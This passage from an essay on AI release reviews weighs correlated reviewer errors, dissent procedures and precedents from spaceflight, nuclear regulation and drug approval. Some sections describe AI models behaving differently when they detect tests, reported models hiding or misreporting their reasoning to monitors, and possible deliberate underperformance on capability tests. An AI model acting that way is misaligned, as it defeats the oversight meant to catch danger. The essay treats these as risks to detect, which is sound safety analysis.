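| All of five | 0.001% | 2.0% | 41% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 3.8% | 2.8% |

If one model in twenty is unsafe and a fifth of misses have a common cause, going from two vetoes to three would block about 260 safe models for each additional unsafe model it stopped. That might still be worthwhile if the unsafe model could kill thousands of people and the safe ones were delayed by only a week or two. The number of safe models blocked would be a little lower if wrongful refusals also had common causes, because reviewers would then tend to refuse the same safe models.

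The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in general terms in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any one of several decision-makers can approve it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. At the error rates in the table, changing Larch's rule from "either reviewer may approve" to "both must approve" would stop 18 more of every 100 unsafe models and block 18 more of every 100 safe ones. If one model in twenty is unsafe, the change is worth making only if releasing an unsafe model does more than 19 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Severe harms easily meet that condition, but rudeness to users probably doesn't.

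*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) also considers how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should need. The answer depends heavily on whether reviewers make the same mistakes. If their misses are unrelated, letting any two of three reviewers approve a release lets through 28 times as many unsafe models as requiring all three. If a fifth of misses have a common cause, the two-of-three rule lets through less than twice as many, while blocking about a tenth as many safe models. The case for unanimity is therefore much weaker when all the reviewers rely on the same evidence, although a majority vote lets each member blame the others.

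### Backups that fail together

Engineers often estimate the reliability of a backup by multiplying failure rates. If a part fails once in 10,000 uses, two independent ones should fail together once in 100 million. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives several examples of how this method goes wrong. In 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines after flying into a cloud of volcanic ash. The industry had considered a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. In 1996, the guidance computer on the Ariane 5 rocket shut down because of a number too large for its software to handle. The backup computer was identical, so it shut down milliseconds later.

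Shared maintenance can also make seemingly separate parts fail together. Several engines failed on a Lockheed L-1011 airliner after the same staff serviced all three and left the seals off the oil lines on each. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft across oceans must now have different people do the same job on each engine. Most release gates have no similar rule for the team that tests a model.

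A backup can even make a system less safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another quickly. Backups add parts, and so more possible interactions. Downer describes an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four, because more engines make an explosion more likely.

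The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this reasoning to people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which warned against simply adding more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sagan described three ways in which extra guards could backfire:

- **Common-mode error:** an added guard might be working for the attackers. At an AI company, each new reviewer with access to an unreleased model is another person who could leak it.
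- **Shirking:** guards may do less because they expect others to do the work. A reviewer might skip the chapter on cyberattacks, assuming that a colleague has read it.
- **Overcompensation:** managers who feel safer may take bigger risks. NASA knew that the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters were unreliable, but before the Challenger disaster it trusted that a second seal would hold if the first one failed. A company might likewise release a more dangerous model because five people had signed the form.

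Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that these effects are real but that nobody knew how large they were. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards stop 84% of attacks, five stop 56%, and six stop none. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Five guards then stop about 92% of attacks. Ten stop about 85% and fifteen about 70%, so adding more still does harm, but the force never becomes useless. With a reduction of 5%, five guards stop 99%.

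Bunn considers the milder version more plausible, since many sites have large guard forces and evidently don't find them useless. Extra people can also make each person more effective. Some guards at US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. They would presumably be more willing to fight in a larger force. A reviewer with doubts about a model may likewise find it easier to object if another reviewer shares them.

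Sagan's three effects may also differ in importance. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated them in *How a System Backfires* and found that common-mode error could make security worse as the number of guards grew. Shirking alone wasted effort without making security worse, though it added to the damage from common-mode error. These results come from a model with assumed numbers, not from observations of real guards.

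Ghaffarzadegan also mentions the engineer George Apostolakis, who doubted that extra guards were really backups, because each one might not be able to do the whole job. This objection applies well to AI companies. If an advisory group has seven members but only one understands biology, the company has only one reviewer for biological weapons.

### Nurses checking each other's work

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, but there is little good evidence that this works. A review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found 13 relevant studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three, from Finland, linked double-checking to fewer errors. Another found no significant link, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 studies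 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

In a large Australian trial published in 1992, three hospital wards for older patients gave 129,234 doses, either switching between single and double checks or always using double checks. Recorded errors fell 29% with double-checking, from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses. A second nurse who independently caught nine mistakes in ten would be expected to reduce errors far more. Koyama and colleagues rated the trial only fair, partly because it relied on staff to report some kinds of error.

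The good-quality study that found no significant link was a simulation in which researchers planted errors. Of the pairs told to double-check, 67% missed a wrong dose, compared with 91% of those using a single check. The difference is large, but with only 43 pairs it could be due to chance. The researchers also used a different drug for each group, so nurses may have been more careful with one drug than the other.

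These results may be weak because the second check is rarely separate from the first. In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. The hospital's policy required two nurses to check most medicines independently, without either telling the other what to expect. Of the 3,563 doses that needed such a check, only 36, or 1%, got one. For another 92.5%, one nurse first gave the other information, such as the drug's name.

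These prompted checks had no measurable benefit. When policy required double-checking, the observers found 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses did it and 71 when they didn't. But for medicines that didn't require it, they found 29 errors per 100 doses when nurses chose to double-check and 37 when they didn't. The observers didn't assign the checks at random, so other differences may explain this. People may also check more carefully when they have a reason to than when they do it dozens of times a day.

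Because truly independent checks were so rare, the Sydney observations can't show whether they work. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices made a similar point in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, and urged hospitals to keep using independent checks judiciously. The Sydney results are still discouraging for anyone who plans to make reviewers independent by writing it into a policy, because the hospital already had such a policy, with a flow chart.

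### Second readers of mammograms

Breast screening provides better evidence because doctors can find out later which women had cancer. In European programmes, two readers usually examine each mammogram. If they see something suspicious, the clinic may recall the woman for further tests.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 cancer screenings in the Netherlands. Two readers examined each one without knowing the other's decision, and either could recall the woman, much as either of two reviewers with vetoes could stop a release. The first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses, and the second readers' recalls added 82. The second readers also recalled another 530 women who turned out not to have cancer, or about six false alarms for each additional cancer.

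The same figures give a rough estimate of β. Of the women screened, 866 had cancer, including 162 who learned of it between screenings. The first readers missed 250, or 29%. The second readers caught 82 of those 250, or 33%. If they had been as good as the first readers and their misses had been unrelated to the first readers' misses, they would have caught about 71%. The formula gives a β of roughly 0.6.

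Some of these cancers may have been invisible on the mammogram or may have developed later, so no reader could have found them. This is also a common cause, and it affects release reviewers too if the tests don't reveal a model's dangerous ability. If β were 0.6 for two release reviewers who each missed one unsafe model in ten, both would miss it 6.2% of the time. The second reviewer would still help, but much less than if their misses were independent, when both would miss it 1% of the time.

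Whether the second reader knows the first reader's decision also matters. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covered 1.1 million women at 43 English centres, some of which hid the first reader's decision. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second agreed about 75% of the time if they could see that decision and 70% if they couldn't. English centres send disagreements to a third reader or a group, so a second reader who just goes along with the first prevents that extra check.

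When the first reader had found nothing, the second reader asked for a recall about 2.3% of the time, whether or not they knew the first reader's decision. This is reassuring, because the greater danger in a release decision is that one reviewer's approval will make the next one less watchful. But an earlier Dutch study, which Cooper and colleagues describe, found that screening caught 83% of cancers when second readers couldn't see the first decision and 76% when they could. Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in the number of cancers detected. They also warn that centres that hid decisions may have differed in other ways, since even the first readers there recalled fewer women.

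In breast screening, sending disagreements to someone else can limit the extra recalls that a second reader might cause. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS*, a 2026 study of 401,682 women, first readers wanted to recall 9.6% of those at their first screening and second readers 8.9%. After a further look at the disputed cases, the centres recalled only 7.5%. An AI company could likewise investigate a reviewer's objection before deciding whether to release a model. However, mammogram readers get far more practice than release reviewers. In England they must read at least 5,000 cases a year, while an AI company may release only a few major models.

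### What the reviewers of an AI model share

People who approve AI models usually rely on one team's write-up of the test results. Even METR used only Anthropic's own report for its October review.

Reviewers who rely on the same test results can make the same mistake, and this is more likely when a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose testers give the model Larch 200 opportunities to copy its own weights to another computer, and it never takes one. If Larch recognised every case as a test, the result shows only how it behaves when it thinks it is being watched. Larch could behave this way without a secret plan, because training may have taught it to be more cautious with prompts that look like tests. The chief executive, the safety officer and an outside regulator would all see the same result, and could all wrongly conclude that Larch wouldn't copy its weights outside a test.

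Asking a second team to repeat the test won't help if Larch recognises the new cases too. Reviewers could search its written reasoning for mentions of a test, but a model may behave differently without mentioning why. Records of its ordinary work would be more useful, because Larch would be less likely to take that work for a test. But those records don't exist until the company has allowed some real use, so they are least available at the gate for internal use.

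Reviewers may also rely on the opinions of the same small group of staff. In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of its entry-level researchers. The model did so well on most of the relevant tests that the tests could no longer rule this out. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, and its conclusion about risk depended on the survey's result.

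The sixteen people worked for the same company, and many probably used the model in similar ways and talked to one another about it, so they may have made the same mistakes. If the errors in n people's opinions have a correlation of ρ (rho), their average is about as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.3, which is only a guess, 16 opinions are about as informative as three independent ones.

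Staff estimates of how much the model increased their productivity also varied widely, from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, according to a passage from Anthropic's report on the model quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *Special edition*, an AI newsletter. At least one test also pointed towards greater ability. With an experimental scaffold, software that organises a model's work, Opus 4.6 made a program run 427 times as fast. Anthropic associated a 300-fold improvement with about 40 hours of expert work, according to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. Doing well on one task doesn't show that a model can replace a researcher, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the survey.

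Anyone who used that survey to approve the release relied on the same 16 people, though Anthropic was open about the difficulty. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had made the right decision about the release, but that its process was breaking down and might lead to the wrong decision for a later model.

METR's review also shows that an outsider can contribute without running new tests. METR found that one of the 16 had never directly answered whether Opus 4.6 was less than 50% likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. A board member who read only the conclusion could not have known this.

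### Making reviews more separate

The easiest change would be to have each reviewer submit a written judgement before seeing anyone else's, then meet to discuss disagreements. The company's software should enforce this order, given how few nurses in Sydney followed the written policy. England's screening software can replace the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered", but the second reader can turn that setting off. An AI company could use a similar setting that reviewers can't turn off.

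Separate judgements don't help much if reviewers all rely on the same faulty evidence, so they also need different evidence. Downer calls the engineering version of this idea "functional diversity". Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, because conditions that disrupt one instrument may not affect the others. For Larch, one reviewer could study the test scores, another could read the full records of what the model did during tests and internal use, and an outside reviewer could design new tests without consulting the company's testers. SUBSAFE divides its reviews in a similar way.

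Each serious danger needs to be detectable from at least two of these sources. If only the internal records could show that Larch was hiding an ability, and only one person read them, the company would have made that person a single point of failure. Dividing the evidence by subject has the same weakness, which is why Apostolakis objected to counting guards.

Extra reviewers will still make some of the same mistakes. In experiments that Downer describes, backups with different designs were safer than identical ones, but less safe than fully independent ones would be. People with similar training tend to solve a problem in similar ways, and many AI safety testers know each other and read the same papers. Reviewers from other fields, such as fraud investigation or computer security, might make different mistakes, though they would need more time to understand the model.

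Staff surveys would be more useful if people answered before discussing the question and if reviewers saw every answer as well as the average. The company could also compare opinions with results, for example by giving Opus 4.6 and several new researchers the same week of work and asking judges to rate the output without knowing who produced it.

Companies could also measure how often reviewers miss the same flaws. Suppose a company plants 20 flaws in a practice file, and two reviewers working separately each find 15. If their misses were unrelated, about one flaw would get past both. If four get past both, the reviewers share four of their five misses, and a third reviewer with the same file and training probably won't add much. The real overlap is likely to be higher than the test suggests, since the company can plant only the kinds of flaw it already knows about.

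## What happens when a reviewer objects?

A reviewer who notices a danger others missed still has to persuade someone to act on it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can only advise, so its objections matter only if leaders listen. Supporters of a single decision-maker expect that leaders usually will listen, while supporters of vetoes expect them to dismiss objections when a launch is close. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many objections their reviewers have made. Records of objections are much better in spaceflight, nuclear regulation and drug approval.

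### Challenger

On 27 January 1986, the day before NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. This worried engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of each booster, and cold rubber is stiffer and slower to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. After the coldest earlier launch, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C), engineers had found that soot had blown past some of them.

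On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, told NASA in a telephone conference that the company recommended against launching below 53°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later reconstructed the call from testimony. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice, so at that point Thiokol had something close to a veto.

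Thiokol dropped its objection to the launch within an hour. Its managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch with sketches and photographs until they realised that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, then said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Only four managers, including Mason and Lund, took part in the final decision, and they didn't poll the engineers. The company returned to the call and recommended launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

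### Who had to prove what

Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified. The engineers couldn't prove it. Soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F (24°C), so the link with cold wasn't obvious, and Boisjoly had no measurements to show how much worse a colder launch would be. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

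When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof decides the outcome. Suppose reviewers can prove 30% of unsafe AI models unsafe and 60% of safe ones safe, and their proofs are never wrong. If the company releases a model unless someone proves it unsafe, it releases 70% of unsafe models and delays no safe ones. If it holds a model back until someone proves it safe, it releases no unsafe models and delays 40% of safe ones.

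### The officials who never heard

The engineers' objection also didn't reach the most senior decision-makers. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy and his boss, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. They discussed the weather in the booster recovery area but didn't mention the argument about the seals. Mulloy considered that a matter for his own level and thought they had resolved it. Aldrich, the launch director, the head of the Kennedy Space Center and Jesse Moore, the NASA official in charge of space flight, all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director said that NASA wouldn't have launched if they had known. He said this with hindsight, but the commission also thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

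They had missed earlier warnings too. NASA had put a formal restriction on launches in July 1985 because of damage to the seals, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row without Moore or Aldrich knowing. The several inches of paperwork certifying that Challenger was ready contained nothing about the problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept seal damage as normal, which would explain how so many people could sign those papers in good faith.

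Objections can disappear in a chain of command without anyone meaning to hide them. If a serious objection has to go through three managers, and each passes it on 80% of the time, it reaches the top only 51% of the time (0.8³). An objector who can write directly to the final decision-maker avoids this problem.

### Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers tried three times to get the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. The manager who chaired the mission team asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for the images and, when nobody said they did, had the request dropped. One engineer wrote an email warning that the damage might be extremely dangerous but didn't send it to the managers. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing its crew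 of seven.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It found that the engineers had again been expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe, this time without the pictures they needed. NASA created its technical authority in response.

Someone reviewing an AI model could easily end up in the same position. If a reviewer asks for another week to test whether the model Larch is hiding an ability, and the chief executive refuses because nobody has shown that it is, the reviewer can't answer that objection without running the tests. A company could avoid this by letting the reviewer order a limited amount of extra testing, perhaps two weeks per release, even if the reviewer can't block the release.

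### Objections on paper

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees nuclear power plants, has two formal procedures for employees who disagree with it. NRC (2014) said that an informal conversation is enough in the vast majority of cases. If it isn't, an employee can use one of these procedures, the non-concurrence process, before the agency makes a decision. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) explained that this process is open to staff whose job is to review and comment on a draft. The objector fills in one part of a form and their supervisor fills in another. The NRC then adds its own evaluation, and the objection can accompany the draft to the managers who must approve it. If the Challenger paperwork had included a form like this, Moore and Aldrich would have had a chance to read Boisjoly's objection before the launch.

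The other procedure, called a differing professional opinion, lets an employee challenge a position the agency has already adopted. A small panel studies the challenge, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal. Neither procedure gives the objector a veto.

In 2013, Michael Peck, the NRC's former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the agency's differing professional opinion process to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that important equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. A review panel disagreed, and the agency rejected Peck's appeal in 2014. The plant kept running, but the NRC had to answer Peck's argument in writing, and outsiders can read both sides.

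The procedures have often been slow. In *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process*, the NRC's inspector general told the agency to set expectations for response times and keep objectors informed, and wanted the written rules finished by the end of 2011. The agency reviewed both procedures again in 2018 (Harrison, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, 2018). Its July 2023 rules for differing professional opinions added a "rapid resolution process" and new time goals (NRC, 2023). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) still recommended faster decisions and ways to settle disputes before they reach senior managers.

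A slow answer to an objection may be tolerable for a reactor that will run for decades, but an AI company that took six months to answer might have released the model's successor by then. The company would need to answer within days or hold the release until it did.

### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the muscles. It mainly affects boys, who typically lose the ability to walk at about 12 or 13. In June 2023, Peter Marks, who ran the part of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that regulates gene therapies, approved it for four- and five-year-olds who could still walk. He overruled both the review team and senior colleagues in a *Center Director Decisional Memo*. The FDA required the manufacturer, Sarepta, to confirm the benefit in a larger trial.

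That trial, with 125 boys, missed its main goal. After a year, the treated boys had improved by 0.65 points more than the others on a movement scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Sarepta had designed the trial to detect a difference of 2.2 points. The company instead cited other measures, such as the time the boys took to get up from the floor, on which the treated group did 0.64 seconds better. Singer and Wang (2024), in *BLA Integrated Clinical and Clinical Pharmacology Review Memorandum*, recommended that the FDA refuse. They argued that Sarepta hadn't planned how to correct for testing so many measures, so nobody could tell whether these results were due to chance.

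The reviewers' superiors agreed with them. In the FDA's *Office Director Memorandum*, Lola Fashoyin-Aje, who directed the office that did the clinical review, recorded that Marks intended to override three offices. Marks overrode them in June 2024 and extended the approval to nearly all patients aged four and over. This included those who could no longer walk, although Sarepta had submitted data on only eight such patients. In a second memo, Marks acknowledged that the trial had failed on its main measure but found the other results compelling. The FDA had accepted two of those other measures as the main test for other Duchenne drugs, and patients had few alternatives.

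By June 2025, the FDA had received two reports of fatal liver failure after treatment, both in patients who could no longer walk. Sarepta stopped supplying the drug to such patients in the United States. In November, the FDA (2025) withdrew its approval for them and added its most prominent type of warning to the label.

The reviewers had not predicted these deaths. Fashoyin-Aje had called the known risks acceptable, and Marks agreed with the reviewers about safety but not about whether the drug worked. But an uncertain benefit is less likely to outweigh a risk that nobody has noticed yet. A refusal would have kept most patients who couldn't walk from receiving Elevidys outside trials, though some might still have died in the trials.

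Fashoyin-Aje also wanted Sarepta to run one more trial in the patients the company thought most likely to benefit, and warned that a broad approval would make such a trial very hard to run. Outside medicine too, overriding a reviewer can remove the best chance of finding out who was right.

### Does dissent without a veto change anything?

*Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examined the files of all 174 new drugs the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015 and found recorded disagreements in 42 (24%). In 12 cases, people disagreed about whether to approve the drug at all, and the FDA approved 11 of those with conditions such as a further study or a plan for managing risks. This may mean that the objectors won a compromise, but the paper doesn't report how often undisputed drugs came with the same conditions. It also leaves out drugs the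 FDA refused, so it misses the cases where objectors most clearly succeeded.

A more encouraging follow-up, *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* (Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023), found that the FDA later took safety action, such as adding a warning, on 38% of the disputed drugs and 62% of the others. Disputed drugs were also more likely to carry the FDA's strongest warning from the start (48% against 31%). Eadie and colleagues suggest that arguments during the review led the FDA to deal with problems early. That is plausible, but a drug that starts with a strong warning also has less need of a new one, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

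If the same thing happens at AI companies, an objection that fails to stop a release may still lead to better safeguards or a smaller launch. Those changes are valuable when a model's risks are manageable, but they help much less when the reviewer objects that no available safeguard is good enough.

### The case for overruling

Reviewers can be too cautious, and a decision-maker who could never overrule them would have to accept all their mistakes. If a boy is losing the ability to walk, waiting two years for better evidence can mean he gets the drug too late. Delaying an AI model that fixes a security flaw can also do harm.

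A reviewer who is often wrong can still be worth listening to. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and a reviewer objects to 80% of the unsafe ones and 20% of the safe ones. The reviewer then objects to 40 unsafe models and 190 safe ones, so 83% of the objections are mistaken. Even so, a chief executive would do better to overrule every objection than to accept them all only if releasing an unsafe model did less than 4.75 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. For the severe harms that release gates are meant to prevent, the ratio is surely much higher.

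Decision-makers who overrule experts are sometimes more cautious than the experts. The FDA often asks committees of outside experts to vote on a drug, and RAPS, in *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*, describes a study in which the agency was usually the more cautious side. But *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, reports the opposite for new drugs. The FDA's decision differed from the committee's vote in 25 of 207 cases, and in 20 of those the agency approved the drug.

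Marks's process was good, whatever one thinks of his decision. He read the reviews, discussed them with the staff, explained where he disagreed and signed the explanation. The FDA published it along with the dissent, so anyone can check his reasoning against what happened later. An AI company's chief executive could follow the same process and explain the decision in two pages.

### The Deployment Safety Board

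The earliest well-known dispute at an AI company dates from 2022. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft has said that the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them for several models, including GPT-4.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed the test. Al-Sibai reported early signs of a test there in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had bypassed the board. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that it had run small tests without prior review and said the board had approved them afterwards.

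Other details are less certain. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an April 2026 New Yorker investigation found that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft had gone ahead anyway. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reported that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

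Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the company's directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. According to Hagey, Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Altman later said OpenAI's lawyers had exempted another model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review, and that the company's top lawyer denied saying so. These are accounts of private conversations, so they deserve more caution than the India test, which Microsoft confirmed.

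If Hagey's account is right, Toner caught the error by asking for the document. Directors should routinely receive the signed approval instead of relying on the chief executive's summary. The India test exposed a different weakness, because Microsoft already had the model and evidently nothing in its software prevented it from starting a test without approval. An AI company could treat a model like an uncertified batch of medicine, blocking it from its public servers until the system has recorded every required approval.

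### GPT-4o

OpenAI had little time to test GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, and some employees complained that the company had rushed the work. An OpenAI representative, quoted in the Sun Journal, said the safety team had the full support of top executives. They had agreed in April that if the team found anything alarming in its tests, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution because it's easier to accept an objection when there is something else to release.

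A year later, an objection failed to stop an update to the same model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people excessively and could encourage their anger or support rash decisions. By the company's account, the update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial had liked it, but some expert testers who tried it by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for excessive flattery at the time, and it went ahead because of the good results. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release, and publicly admitted on 2 May that launching it had been the wrong decision.

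OpenAI didn't say how many testers had objected, who heard them or who made the decision. Much like Boisjoly, the testers could see that something was wrong but had no numbers to counter the favourable ones, though the harm was on a different scale. Flattery isn't among the severe risks that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers, so the SAG may never have been involved.

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even without perfect measurements. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for flattery, and let some users try new versions early. The promise about blocking launches matters most, because a tester no longer needs a bad score to have a valid objection. But OpenAI didn't give the testers a veto or name the person who would weigh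 their views.

### Grok 4

In August 2025, Microsoft was preparing to offer Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on its cloud service. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), which summarises a report in The Verge, says that testers who attacked the model to look for faults reported "ugly" results, and that Microsoft offered it only to selected customers in a private preview. If that is accurate, the warning led Microsoft to restrict the release but not to cancel it. Microsoft may have found it easier to be cautious because Grok 4 was another company's product.

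### Staff objections in 2026

OpenAI has also sometimes heeded warnings, as when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Two months later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates.

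Employees told Mills that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that some of the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

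OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, and it's unlikely that they all invented the same worry. But they are a small part of the two companies' staff, they spoke anonymously, and worried people have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. Mills doesn't describe a specific release that an executive approved over someone's formal objection. The models were still unreleased, so the story is evidence of serious disagreement inside the companies, but not yet of anyone being overruled.

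Some senior people have said similar things publicly. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe." Altman has praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. So the executives and the worried employees may agree about much of the danger and disagree mainly about what to do next.

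One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies. That would satisfy someone who objects only to public release, but not someone who thinks the model is too dangerous for employees to use or that its successor shouldn't be trained. A procedure for objections would therefore have to cover internal use and training as well as release. If each company kept a form like the NRC's with every such decision, its board could see how many of the people who spoke to Mills had objected formally, which models they objected to, and what answer they received.

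## Do reviewers stay, and do they stay independent?

The employees who spoke to Mills may leave before anyone answers their objections. Those who stay may find it harder to object as their shares in the company become more valuable. Either outcome would weaken the case for internal vetoes, because a veto protects the public only while someone knowledgeable and independent holds it.

### What a company loses when a reviewer leaves

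Suppose a reviewer who has read the files on eight earlier models resigns a month before the model Larch is ready. The reviewer remembers that the company once launched a model with a test unfinished, promised to finish it within weeks, and never did. A new reviewer who finds that decision in the files may take it for a normal precedent.

The reviewer also knows how the tests mislead. If a model tends to stop halfway through one of the biology tests, its low score may reflect unwillingness rather than inability, but a newcomer sees only the low score. Colleagues also listen to someone who has been right before, and a successor has to earn that influence. A former senior OpenAI employee said that Aleksander Madry, the first head of the company's preparedness work, had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

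Even modest turnover breaks up a small group quickly. If each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of leaving within a year, independently of the others, the chance that all five remain is 17% (0.7⁵) after one year and 3% after two. The chance that all five leave within one year is only about 0.2%, but a reorganisation or a dispute over a launch can drive several people out together. A one-in-twenty chance of a dispute that made everyone quit would raise the chance of losing the whole group that year to about 5%.

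OpenAI's turnover has been higher than that at times. When it set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included five of its own technical leaders. By April 2025, only two of the five were still in the same or similar jobs.

### Who has led OpenAI's preparedness work

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes. The team's leadership has changed repeatedly, and it had no head for about ten of its first 33 months.

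| Period | Who led the work | How the period ended |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | OpenAI moved Madry to work on AI reasoning |
| July 2024 to about March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Candela became an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI |
| About March 2025 to February 2026 | No head; several teams shared the work | OpenAI advertised the post in December and hired from outside |
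| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | OpenAI divided the work by subject |
| Since then | A leader for each type of risk, reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety | |

OpenAI didn't announce either of the first two departures when they happened. In April 2025 it said it had brought its safety governance together under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years. So someone was in charge of the most important judgements during the gap, even though OpenAI had no head of preparedness.

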